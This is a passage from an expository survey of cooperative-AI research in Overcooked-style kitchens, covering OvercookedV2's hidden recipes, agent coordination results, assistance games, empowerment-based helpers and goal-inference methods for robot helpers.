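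The larger change is the recipe. At the start of each episode, the game picks one at random from a list, with equal odds, and it can pick again after each correct delivery. An indicator block in the wall displays the current recipe to any player close enough to read it. This map of the layout Grounded Coordination Simple comes from CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, the documentation for a reimplementation:

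```
CCBCCCCC
C  C=  O
R +Lu+ X
C  C=  T
CCBCCCCC
```

R marks the indicator, u the pot, X the delivery point, L a button and + the starting positions. The player on the left can read the indicator but cannot reach the pot, and has only broccoli (B), which neither recipe uses. The player on the right has onions, tomatoes, plates and the delivery point, but is too far away to read the indicator. Pressing the button displays the recipe on the button's tile, where the player on the right can see it. In CoGrid, the pair loses 5 points for pressing the button, and the recipe stays visible for 10 timesteps.

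A correct soup earns 20 points. Designers can also set a penalty for wrong soups, and Gessler and colleagues deducted 20 points for each. Without a penalty, the cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups. The researchers calculate that the penalty reduces this strategy's expected return to zero, but that seems slightly too low. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so after serving the wrong soup, the cook is certain to get the next one right. In the long run, two-thirds of its soups are correct, for an average of 6.7 points per soup. Over eight deliveries, it would earn about 49 points.

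### How the cook can find out

Gessler and colleagues designed three classes of layout, each with a simpler and a more complex version. The classes differ in what the informed player can do to pass on the recipe.

In the grounded coordination layouts, the informed player can press a button that displays the recipe, which carries a penalty, or send a signal without one, for example by putting broccoli on a particular counter. The button is a grounded channel because it displays the true recipe whatever the player who pressed it intended. Broccoli on the middle counter conveys the recipe only if both players use the same code. Two agents that train together will usually agree on a code and avoid the button's penalty, but the button is the safe choice with a stranger.

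The test-time protocol layouts have no button (in the simple version, an ordinary counter replaces it and the rest of the map is unchanged). Instead, the game signals when a delivery is correct, so the cook can learn its partner's code by trial and error. Suppose the informed player puts broccoli on the top counter for one soup and on the bottom counter for the other, but the cook doesn't know which is which. The cook's first soup is a guess, with an expected value of zero. Either result reveals the code, so every later soup can be correct. In a game with ten deliveries, two strangers would average 180 points, compared with 200 for a pair that already shared the code. Not knowing a partner's code therefore lowers the score only slightly, provided that the cook can learn during the game and the partner is consistent.

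In the demo cook layouts, the informed player can show the recipe by starting to cook it. CoGrid's map of Demo Cook Simple, where o and t are the onions and tomatoes on the right, looks like this:

```
CCCCCRBCoCC
O      C  =
C     +u+ X
T      C  =
CCCCCRBCtCC
```

The player on the left can read the indicators and put ingredients in the shared pot, but has no plates and cannot deliver. The player on the right can see one tile past the pot, just short of the indicators. If the left-hand player puts an onion in the pot, the other can infer that the order is for onion soup and add more onions. They need no prior agreement, because adding the onion is both a step towards the soup and a clue to the order. Gessler and colleagues kept the penalty for wrong soups in these layouts, but CoGrid's version drops it, according to its documentation.

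### The recipe as a hidden goal

OvercookedV2 has a counterpart for each main part of an assistance game.

| Assistance game | OvercookedV2 |
|---|---|
| Reward parameters θ | The current recipe |
| Set of possible goals Θ | Two soups, each with three units of one ingredient |
| Prior P₀ | Even odds for each soup |
| Human | The player who can see the indicator |
| Helper | The player who cannot |
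| Reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | 20 for the soup on the indicator, −20 for the other, less the cost of the button |
| Helper's history h | What the helper has done and has seen within two tiles |

The helper's reward depends on θ, so the same pot of onion soup can earn 20 points in one episode and lose 20 in the next. A good helper must therefore behave differently in the same kitchen depending on what it has learned from its partner. The researchers gave their networks a memory because an agent without one could not retain the recipe once it was no longer visible.

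In a standard assistance game, θ stays fixed until the end, but in OvercookedV2 it can change after every correct soup. A game of OvercookedV2 is therefore more like a series of short assistance games with the same partner, whose signals keep their meaning when the goal changes. The informed player also may not see what the helper is doing, whereas both players in a standard assistance game see the whole state. In the test-time layouts, the delivery signal gives the helper direct information about the reward, which the helper doesn't get in a standard assistance game.

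The recipe is also an unusual kind of human goal. It is a fact about the kitchen that one player can see, and a button can reveal it accurately. People's wishes have no such display, and a helper that asks about them can get a vague or mistaken answer. The player who sees the recipe avoids this problem because the recipe is exact and the player didn't choose it.

Having only two soups also makes the goal easy to infer. A helper that guesses is right half the time, and one ingredient in the pot is enough to identify the recipe. The inference is already harder with the three recipes in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, which all use both onions and tomatoes, in the proportions two to one, one to one and one to two. If the recipes are equally likely and a partner fetches a random ingredient from the chosen one, seeing them take an onion first raises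 the probability of the soup with two onions from 33 to only 44 per cent. OvercookedV2's layout format allows ten ingredients, enough for 220 different three-ingredient recipes, although Gessler and colleagues used at most four recipes in their experiments.

Gessler and colleagues present OvercookedV2 as a coordination problem between trained agents. Its most important difference from assistance is that one of these agents takes the human's role. In self-play, the informed player can signal the recipe with any code the cook happens to understand. Recordings show these agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter to announce the recipe. A cook that reads this signal perfectly has learned its training partner's habits, and there is no reason to expect a person to share them.

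### Watching, guessing and pressing the button

A small example shows when the helper should act on what it has seen and when the pair should pay to reveal the recipe. Suppose the two soups are equally likely, a correct one earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The helper sees its partner pick up an ingredient that matches the recipe with probability p. It may not match if the partner has made a mistake or is only clearing a counter. If the helper makes the soup that the ingredient suggests, its expected reward is

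20p − 20(1 − p) = 20(2p − 1).

A helper that knew the recipe would earn 20. Revealing it is therefore worth

20 − 20(2p − 1) = 40(1 − p),

and pays only if it costs less than this.

| Probability that the ingredient matches | Expected reward from guessing | Most the pair should pay to reveal the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 4 |

If pressing the button deducts 5 points, it is worth pressing only when p is below 0.875.

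The helper could also keep watching. Suppose p is 0.8 and it sees a second ingredient whose chance of matching is independent of the first. The two ingredients agree 68 per cent of the time, and the soup they suggest is then correct with a probability of 94 per cent, so the button is no longer worth 5 points. If they disagree, the odds are even again and the pair should press it. The expected reward from this plan is

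0.68 × 17.65 + 0.32 × (20 − 5) = 16.8,

compared with 15 for pressing the button immediately and 12 for guessing after one ingredient. Waiting is best if it costs less than 1.8 points. A pair that earns 140 points in 400 timesteps loses 0.35 for each step it waits, so the second ingredient has to appear within about five timesteps.

In Grounded Coordination Simple, only the informed player can reach the button that shows the recipe, and each press loses 5 points. That player already knows the recipe, so it has to judge how sure the cook is. Pressing the button is a waste if the cook has understood a signal that carries no penalty, but skipping it loses the pair much more than 5 points if the cook has misread that signal. In Grounded Coordination Ring, the cook can reach a button too, so it can look up the recipe when it is unsure of the goal.

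### How the first agents did

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. They had already used two of these, self-play and state augmentation, on the original layouts. There, state augmentation, which has agents practice from other agents' states, had removed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play. Fictitious co-play trained each agent with 24 partners, made by saving eight self-play agents at three points in their training.

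The fourth method, other-play, aims to prevent arbitrary codes. At the start of every training episode, it randomly either swaps the two recipe ingredients or leaves them alone in what each agent sees, separately for each agent, so one agent may see an onion where the other sees a tomato. A rule such as "broccoli on the middle counter means onions" then fails half the time, so the agents gain nothing by learning it, but a rule such as "make whatever is already in the pot" still works. The method requires designers to know in advance which parts of a layout are interchangeable.

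The table gives average scores over 500 games per pairing, with self-play before the slash and cross-play after it.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
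| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Agents trained by self-play did well with their usual partners but very badly with others, and their average cross-play scores were negative in the grounded and test-time layouts. The rules make a misunderstanding especially damaging because the order stays the same after the cook serves the wrong soup. If two agents use opposite codes, the informed player repeats the signal and the cook makes the same mistake again. Gessler and colleagues saw some mismatched pairs serve one wrong soup after another, while others stopped working. Scores in Grounded Coordination Simple had a standard deviation of 124, so some pairs probably shared a code by luck.

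State augmentation helped most in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Cooking actions mean about the same thing whoever performs them, so a helper that has practised with pots started by other agents can learn to continue with the same ingredient, even with a new partner. In the grounded and test-time layouts, the helper can see a marker on a counter thousands of times without learning what a new partner means by it. Cross-play scores there rose by at most 38 points and stayed below zero. This is good evidence that the new kitchens test more than familiarity with unusual states, although Demo Cook Simple largely tests that familiarity.

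Fictitious co-play had the highest cross-play scores in the grounded and test-time layouts, but these were still very low. All 16 cross-play averages in these four layouts are below the roughly 49 points that a cook could earn from eight deliveries by alternating the soups. By that standard, none of the methods produced a helper that got any average benefit from paying attention to an unfamiliar partner.

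Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested 37 scenarios from popular multi-agent environments to see whether agents need memory and information that only a teammate has. Memory improved scores in just 43 per cent of them. The researchers say their measures support the change in design from Overcooked to OvercookedV2. One of these measures is how much better an observer who knows a player's history can predict the player's action after also learning what the teammate has seen. But a player can act only on what it has seen itself, so this measure should be zero if the observer has the player's complete history. A positive value depends on how the researchers shortened or summarised that history, and is at most a rough sign that private information matters.

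### Later attempts to read the partner

Some of the difficulty in Demo Cook Simple came from how the agents saw the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues placed each agent's view inside an otherwise blank map of the whole layout, which made it easy to learn habits tied to fixed positions. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used an image centred on the agent instead. Other-play scored 117 in cross-play, up from 47 in the original study, and even plain self-play reached 104, close to what state augmentation had achieved in the original. The two studies also differ in other ways.

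Benintendi and colleagues also gave each agent a map of its partner's attention, showing how much weight the partner's network gave each part of the image one timestep earlier. An extra training objective encourages the agent to attend to the objects its partner will focus on next. The idea comes from people, who often follow each other's gaze to agree on what they are doing. The agent receives only the part of the map within its own view, so that the map doesn't leak the recipe. The two agents' views overlapped for an average of 262 of the 400 timesteps.

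This method scored 132 in cross-play and 143 in self-play. The small gap suggests that agents that had not trained together could interpret the signal nearly as well as training partners. However, a simpler method that strongly encourages random actions during training scored 125, with a standard error of 14, so the advantage of shared attention in this kitchen is uncertain. Benintendi and colleagues tested their method only with AI agents. With a human partner, an agent would need some way to measure the person's attention, such as eye tracking.

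Another approach is to train a general learner on many past games and hope that it can figure out a new partner from recent events. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with transformers, the type of network used in large language models, in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. These agents receive a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, and their weights do not change during play. Similar agents had adapted well to new tasks when working alone, but in OvercookedV2, agents with unfamiliar partners or layouts often scored lower than agents acting at random and showed little sign of improving during the games. The partners followed fixed policies and the agents could see past rewards, so the task was in some respects easier than an assistance game.

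### Programs that negotiate a code

The high scores that Chirra and colleagues reported in 2026 came from general-purpose language models that write programs, although Gessler and colleagues had expected the test-time layouts to require fundamentally new methods. Each model had up to two hours to write a policy for both roles, test it by pairing it with itself, and revise it. It was told to do well with partners written independently in other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

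The table compares the cross-play scores of programs from four models with the best result for each layout in the 2025 study.

| Layout | Best in 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 6 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
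| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |

Programs from different models also worked together, with higher cross-play scores than any earlier method. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts or describe the problem each one poses, which makes it less likely that the models remembered solutions from their training data. The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues told the models only to maximise self-play, the more capable ones wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

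The code shows how the programs handle a partner they do not understand. In Grounded Coordination Simple, one informed player presses the button when the cook is due to start a new soup or has added the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast the cook works so that it doesn't press too early. In the ring layout, another informed player stands beside the supply of the right ingredient, holds one up, and presses the button only if the cook does nothing for a long time.

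In the test-time layouts, both players can learn. One informed player places a marker, watches which ingredient the cook adds, and remembers the result. It reuses a marker that leads to the right soup and tries a different one if the cook seems confused. A cook in the wide layout considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the behaviour means nothing, and updates their probabilities around each delivery. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, another cook treats the change as a correction and can put the unwanted soup aside. One cook offers its informed partner an empty plate so that the partner can choose which soup to serve.

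This is much closer to an assistance game in which the human teaches. The programs can start without a shared rule and settle on one during the game, unlike the players in the earlier meal example, who relied on the rule about bread and tomatoes.

Some of the success may come from common starting points. Several programs for Test-Time Simple begin with the top counter for the first recipe, and in CoGrid's map that recipe's ingredient is at the top of the cook's room. This code follows from the layout, so independent programs can find it, and a person who knew the layout might too. It is harder to imagine a person using other codes, such as one in which the informed player stands on the left facing left for one soup and on the right facing right for the other.

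### Nobody at the indicator

None of these experiments put a person, or a model of one, in the informed role. Gessler and colleagues released an interface that lets people play OvercookedV2 but left tests with human players to future work. Chirra and colleagues paired their agents with bots trained on records of human play, but in the card game Hanabi. Other researchers still recruit people for the original kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, for example, the 73 participants played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and every order in both kitchens is for onion soup.

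Researchers could try using a model trained to imitate humans as the player who sees the recipe, but the 2019 recordings are of little use for training it because both players already knew what to cook. It would need recordings of people who can see a recipe that their partner cannot. These would show whether people put broccoli on a counter, hold up an onion, press the button every time, or just start cooking and expect the other player to follow.

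## Helpers that are not told the reward or the meal

OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from the cook during play, but the cook is still trained on the score, so it can learn that only a soup matching the recipe earns points. A robot helping someone in their own kitchen would have no score to learn from. Several projects give the helper less information than OvercookedV2 does. One withholds the reward even during training, and others make the helper work out which meal a person wants. Some of these projects use the Overcooked-AI code, while the rest share only its cooking theme.

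### Maximising the human's influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) keeps the onion-soup game but doesn't give the helper the reward. It trains the helper to maximise the human's empowerment, which is how much the human's choice of action affects what happens later. The usual approach is to infer a reward from the human's actions and maximise that, but a slightly wrong estimate can make the helper harmful.

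Suppose a person holding an onion is equally likely to head for the left pot or the right pot. If both routes are clear, the later state of the kitchen shows which pot the person chose. If the helper is blocking the right pot, the onion ends up in the left one whatever the person tries. The helper should therefore step aside so that the person's choice affects the outcome, and it can work this out without knowing the reward for soup.

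The formal measure is the mutual information between the human's current action aₜᴴ and a later state s⁺:

I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) = E[ log( P(s⁺ | sₜ, aₜᴴ) / P(s⁺ | sₜ) ) ].

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer states are more likely. In the example, the mutual information is one bit when both routes are clear and zero when the helper blocks one. The helper maximises the discounted sum over the game,

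Emp(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

so it may accept less influence for the human now in return for more later.

The paper calls this "effective" empowerment because it uses the human's actual behaviour. Earlier measures were based on the most influence a person could have, including over outcomes they would never seek. Using actual behaviour also limits the measure, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the human's action. Someone who goes left nine times out of ten contributes at most 0.47 bits at that moment, and someone who always goes left contributes nothing. A skilled and consistent cook might therefore give the helper little to maximise.

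The helper can't compute these probabilities exactly in a kitchen, so it learns to estimate them by telling real later states apart from randomly chosen ones. It makes one estimate that takes the human's action into account and one that doesn't. Its reward is the difference between the two, which measures how much the action changed the chance of a later state. This method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR).

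### The results in the onion kitchens

The experiments used a version of the kitchen from JaxMARL, a software package that reimplements Overcooked. The partner was a behaviour-cloned model of a human, and no real people took part. The paper concentrates on Cramped Room and Coordination Ring but also includes results for Asymmetric Advantages. It compares ESR with a method that infers a reward, a helper that acts at random, and Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), an older method that estimates empowerment from how much the results of random actions vary.

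| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, its lead over the random helper was about one soup per game in Cramped Room but only about a tenth of a soup in Coordination Ring. The random helper's 69 points in Cramped Room presumably came mostly from the clone cooking by itself. The reward-inference helper scored 30 points fewer, so it seems to have got in the way. A helper that stood still would have been a useful comparison, because some of ESR's lead may come from staying out of the clone's way.

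### What a fixed goal can test

The helper in this experiment isn't told that the human wants onion soup, but every human it meets wants the same thing, so Θ still has a single entry. The helper trains by trial and error with its partner, and its policy πᴿ(aᴿ | s) depends only on the current state of the kitchen. Like the 2019 networks, it has no memory for collecting evidence about the goal.

The experiment tests whether empowerment can replace the reward as a training signal, which matters because a designer may be unable to write down what people want. It doesn't test whether a trained helper can discover that one person wants onion soup and the next wants tomato, which would require the same helper to play with both.

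The theory in the paper, unlike the experiment, does concern many goals. It assumes that the human is more likely to choose actions with a higher long-run value, with β measuring how strongly value affects the choice. For a sufficiently long horizon, the human's average reward J then satisfies

J ≥ (e/β) · √Emp.

The average is taken over a prior that spreads the human's possible rewards evenly over all states of the world. A cook doesn't care about most arrangements of onions and plates, so a helper that does well on this average may not be good at helping to prepare a meal. The result is also only a lower bound, and increasing empowerment can raise the bound without raising the reward.

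In one example from Coordination Ring, the empowering ESR agent waits for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one too, although another pot is nearly full. A helper trained on the score would have good reason to finish the fuller pot. Following the human's lead could suit someone with unusual tastes, provided they make the first move. However, the paper warns that maximising a person's influence can conflict with what they want. For example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them having one.

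### Doing the shared steps first

A helper has something to learn about the meal only when the meal can vary. Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper on assistance games includes a small kitchen where the robot does the steps common to all the possible dishes before it asks the human which one to make. This adds a question to the sandwich and soup example, where the meat is prepared first. Suppose the human wants one of three pies, all of which need the same crust. The crust takes ten timesteps to make, and the human is too busy to answer questions until that time has passed. A robot that must learn the goal before acting would wait, while one that plans its questions and cooking together can make the crust and then ask about the filling. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly write that an assistant should complement its user's actions, not just predict or replace them.

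A robot that does the shared steps first can also make the human's next action more informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that exploits this. In their kitchen, plain oatmeal needs water, oats and salt, while plain parfait needs yogurt, oats and sugar. If the human picks at random from the three ingredients of their dish, they start with oats a third of the time, and the robot then learns nothing about which of the two dishes they want. If the robot has already fetched the oats, any ingredient the human fetches identifies the dish.

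The researchers call a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things there. They measure this by

M(s, h) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals, π̄ᵢ gives the probabilities of the human's next action under goal i, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If D runs from 0 to 1 and four recipes all call for the same next action, M is 0. If two call for one action and two for another, M is 4, and if all four call for different actions, it is 6. The history h matters because fetching a spoon can mean one thing after fetching yogurt and another after fetching vegetables.

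The robot simulates the next four moves, alternating between itself and the human, and considers only the five most likely actions at each step. It then chooses a sequence that is useful for many recipes and likely to provide information. Both criteria were necessary. Robots that considered only usefulness across recipes predicted the goal well but took many unnecessary steps, while those that considered only information took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the goal poorly.

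There were 30 recipes, including pasta, stews, salads and smoothies. The simulated human knew the recipe, and the robot saw every action but received no messages. They took turns, and the human always went first. A perfect pair needed 18.7 steps on average, and a robot that did nothing useful could double that. The table shows how many extra steps each method took.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
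| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The new method typically made its last wrong guess about the recipe around the middle of the task, yet it wasted less than one step because most of its early actions suited several recipes. The comparison with Bayesian Delegation is less informative because that method was designed for players who act at the same time and already share a recipe, and the researchers had to adapt it to a task with neither feature.

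The simulated humans followed scripts and never changed their minds. In two demonstrations with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the human. The robot took one extra step while helping with a kale and tomato smoothie and three with a nut and chocolate parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. These demonstrations show that the system can run on a robot, but they give little evidence of how other people would respond. The kitchen runs on PDDLGym, a general package for planning problems, and shares only its theme with Overcooked-AI.

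### Asking about dinner

People can also describe what they want without naming the dish. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bidirectional Action-Language Inference (BALI) for this situation, using a similar PDDLGym kitchen. The human begins with a broad preference such as "something sweet and healthy" and takes the first action. BALI has to work out the whole meal, whereas the Hierarchical Language Agent mostly carried out commands for single jobs.

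In the open-ended version of the task, the robot has no list of recipes. A language model proposes dishes that fit the human's words and actions, and revises them as the meal progresses. It also rates how strongly each possible dish g and stated preference l calls for a given action a. The robot combines these ratings as

S(a) = Σ w_g · F_g(a) + Σ w_l · F_l(a),

where F is a rating and w its weight, and follows the sequence of actions with the highest total. An action that suits several likely dishes therefore gets credit from each of them.

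The robot also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. It asks if

H(g) > C(t) · log n,

where H(g) is its uncertainty about the dish, measured as entropy, n is the number of dishes it is considering, and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The largest possible value of H(g) is log n, so C(t) sets the fraction of maximum uncertainty at which the robot speaks. With C(t) at 0.5, it would ask if four dishes were equally likely. It would stay quiet if one had a probability of 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, because its uncertainty would then be only 42 per cent of the maximum.

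The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from parfait. For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues treat every answer as equally likely, even when most of the likely dishes are warm.

The evaluation covered 967 simulated meals. In each, the human made one of 30 recipes and gave two preferences that fitted it. In the closed version of the task, the robot had the list of recipes. The other methods in the table include language models that choose actions directly, a method that uses only the human's actions, and GOOD, which infers goals from dialogue. A mistake is an unnecessary step, and accuracy is the share of timesteps in which the robot's top guess was right.

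| Method | Mistakes, no list | Accuracy, no list | Mistakes, with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 13.09 | 56% | 6.20 |
| Large language model | 11.40 | 45% | 6.21 |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 50% | 2.12 |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 57% | 4.98 |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 58% | 1.92 |
| BALI, small model, with questions | 4.10 | 75% | 1.64 |
| BALI, large model, with questions | 3.12 | 79% | not tested |

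Without questions, BALI named the right dish hardly more often than GOOD but made about a third as many mistakes, so most of that improvement must come from something other than its top guess. One likely reason is that BALI chose actions that suited several dishes, and the right dish was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time. Asking questions, about two per meal, mainly improved the top guess. When the robot had the list of options, BALI without questions did only slightly better than the method that used actions alone, so language was most useful when the robot didn't have the list.

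Many examples of how people make each dish helped even more. With these examples and the list, a version of BALI made 0.12 mistakes per meal, and with questions it made none. But a robot in a new home would rarely have 10,000 recorded ways of making every dish its owner might want.

The accuracy figures need some caution. In the open-ended task with questions, the paper reports that BALI's last wrong guess comes within the first 7 per cent of the meal on average, but BALI is wrong at more than a fifth of timesteps, so its last wrong guess must come later than that. The count of mistakes is a safer measure. The task is also less open-ended than its name suggests, since the simulated human always made one of the 30 recipes.

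Three members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project tried the system with a real robot. One asked for something healthy and fetched vegetables that could have gone into several dishes. The robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl, was told the bowl, and helped make a salad. The participant marked one step, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each action.

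### When the other room is out of sight

A helper may know the meal but not how far the human has got with it. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem and that of an unknown goal, in separate environments. Its method, Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, determines when an assistant should share or request information. In the model, either both players know the goal or the assistant must infer it from the human's actions and messages.

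The value of a message depends on how much it would change someone's plan. If the assistant shares a fact, its reward is

KL( plan after hearing the fact ‖ plan before ) − C,

where KL measures how far the action probabilities change and C is the cost of speaking. Suppose the human is 90 per cent likely to start the fries now, but would be only 10 per cent likely to do so if they knew that the burger was still raw. The first term is then 0.8 · ln 9, or about 1.76, and the assistant should speak if C is lower. If the news wouldn't change the plan, the assistant stays silent.

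The cooking test extends the simulator from *Too many cooks*, so it doesn't use the Overcooked-AI code. The four meals are a burger, pasta, ramen, and steak and fries. The players work in separate rooms and can't see into each other's. Food gets cold if one player finishes too early, so the assistant may need to report its own progress or ask about the human's. Ying and colleagues describe completing the dishes as the goal of both players, but the assistant has to find out the state of the other room.

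With a simulated human, pairs using the method finished in 46.8 steps on average, 45 per cent faster than the human alone. Their average total cost, which includes steps, messages and cold food, was 58.1. Silent pairs did worse, at 65.1, and pairs whose assistant reported every completed subtask and regularly asked for updates did worse still, at 72.0.

The hidden-goal experiments used VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the person might want help setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The assistant knew the possible types of goal. In one example, it inferred from a command that the person needed two plates and two forks. When the person opened the fridge, the assistant told them the plates were on the coffee table.

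Twelve people each completed five household tasks, four with different assistants and one alone. They rated the GOMA assistant highest for helpfulness and for understanding their goal. Another assistant, CoELA, inferred goals by the same method, but participants didn't think it understood them. It talked only about its own progress, whereas the GOMA assistant volunteered information they needed. Whether people think an assistant understands their goal can therefore depend on how it uses the inference, as well as on whether the inference is right.

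### Moving the tomatoes

Changing the kitchen can also make a goal easier to infer. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea, known as goal recognition design, to Overcooked-AI. It uses the original code, but with one simulated cook and no helper. The cook has one of two recipes, and an observer has to work out which.

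The researchers measured the difficulty using worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps the cook can take before revealing the goal. Suppose the onions and tomatoes are side by side at the end of a corridor, five steps away. A cook who wants onion soup and one who wants tomato soup make the same first five moves, so the measure is 5. If the tomatoes are in the opposite direction, the first move reveals the goal and the measure is 0.

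Calculating this for every possible kitchen would be slow, so Kasumba and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it from the layout. Their method then repeatedly moves whichever object the network predicts will help most, without putting anything out of reach. In six-by-six kitchens, it made goals easier to recognise than simpler search methods did. However, the researchers assumed that the cook always acted optimally.

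People took part only in a plain grid world, where they walked to a given destination. The researchers recorded the moves of 200 people and trained a model to predict them. The model correctly predicted 84 per cent of new people's moves, compared with 71 per cent for a model that assumes everyone takes a shortest path. The researchers then used the trained model to redesign 30 grids and recruited another 200 people to test these against the original grids and two other sets of redesigns. An inference program identified people's destinations best in the grids redesigned with the trained model. A kitchen designed for a perfect cook may therefore reveal less about a person's goal.

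The method could reduce how much a helper has to guess, but the experiment includes no helper who could benefit. A benchmark designer could also use the same measure to arrange the ingredients so that the goal stays ambiguous for longer.

### Partners with written profiles

*CollabBench* (2026) extends the Overcooked-AI code to give language-model helpers partners with different personalities. It adds an action for sending messages and has five layouts with 15 partner profiles each. The profiles are based on the "Big Five" personality traits and recorded games. A profile might describe an anxious, indecisive player who sends many messages. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reads the profile and plays the partner.

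Scores were 23 per cent lower with these partners than with ordinary ones. But the formal model gives both players the same goal, so the profiles vary φ, the partner's way of playing, and keep θ, the goal, fixed.

The benchmark reports the game score and uses a language model to judge how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the helper was. The table shows the scores and helpfulness ratings. The number before each slash is for the helper in the first player's role, and the number after it is for the helper in the second player's role. One version of GPT-5.2 could see its partner's profile and the principles the judge used.

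| Helper | Game score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the profile | 143 / 135 | 2.68 / 2.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 135 / 137 | 1.63 / 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 137 / 137 | 1.79 / 2.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 135 / 114 | 1.37 / 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 / 86 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 99 / 102 | 0.74 / 0.55 |

The training rewarded the smallest model for its game score, for sending messages and for the judge's ratings of its behaviour. Its results improved in both roles, although it remained well behind the larger models. Fifteen people also tried the trained model, but in the benchmark's household task rather than the kitchen.

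Seeing the profile raised GPT-5.2's score by 8 points in one role and lowered it by 2 in the other. These changes are small compared with the spread of 34 to 53 points between partners. The helpfulness ratings rose much more, although some of that increase may come from knowing the judge's principles. A helper that already knows the orders can deliver about the same number of soups even after learning everything in its partner's profile.

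## The view that assistance needs a benchmark with far more goals

Ghose and colleagues used 30 recipes, which is a lot for research on assistance. Laidlaw and colleagues write that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Success in such games doesn't show whether a learned helper could handle the kinds of goals people really have, and many researchers had dismissed assistance games for more complex problems. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

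A helper can keep a separate probability for each goal when there are only a few, as in the sandwich and soup example. It can't do this with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so it has to learn what goals have in common to help with one it has never encountered.

Early games had few goals partly because solving them exactly took so much computation. Malik and colleagues found that, in a kitchen with two ingredients, the older exact method took about 4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory with four. Their own method solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. They also solved a kitchen with about ten billion states, so a game can have many states and still have few goals.

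Small games have the advantage that researchers can compute the best possible behaviour and examine it. In one version of the sandwich and soup game, the robot starts with meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. Pairs that signalled like this always made the right meal, whereas pairs in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

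### Three requirements for a testbed

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted their game to meet three requirements:

- The set of goals should be complex but structured, like human preferences in other areas.
- There should be various ways to help, which need different amounts of knowledge about the goal.
- University researchers should be able to train agents in it with the computing power they have.

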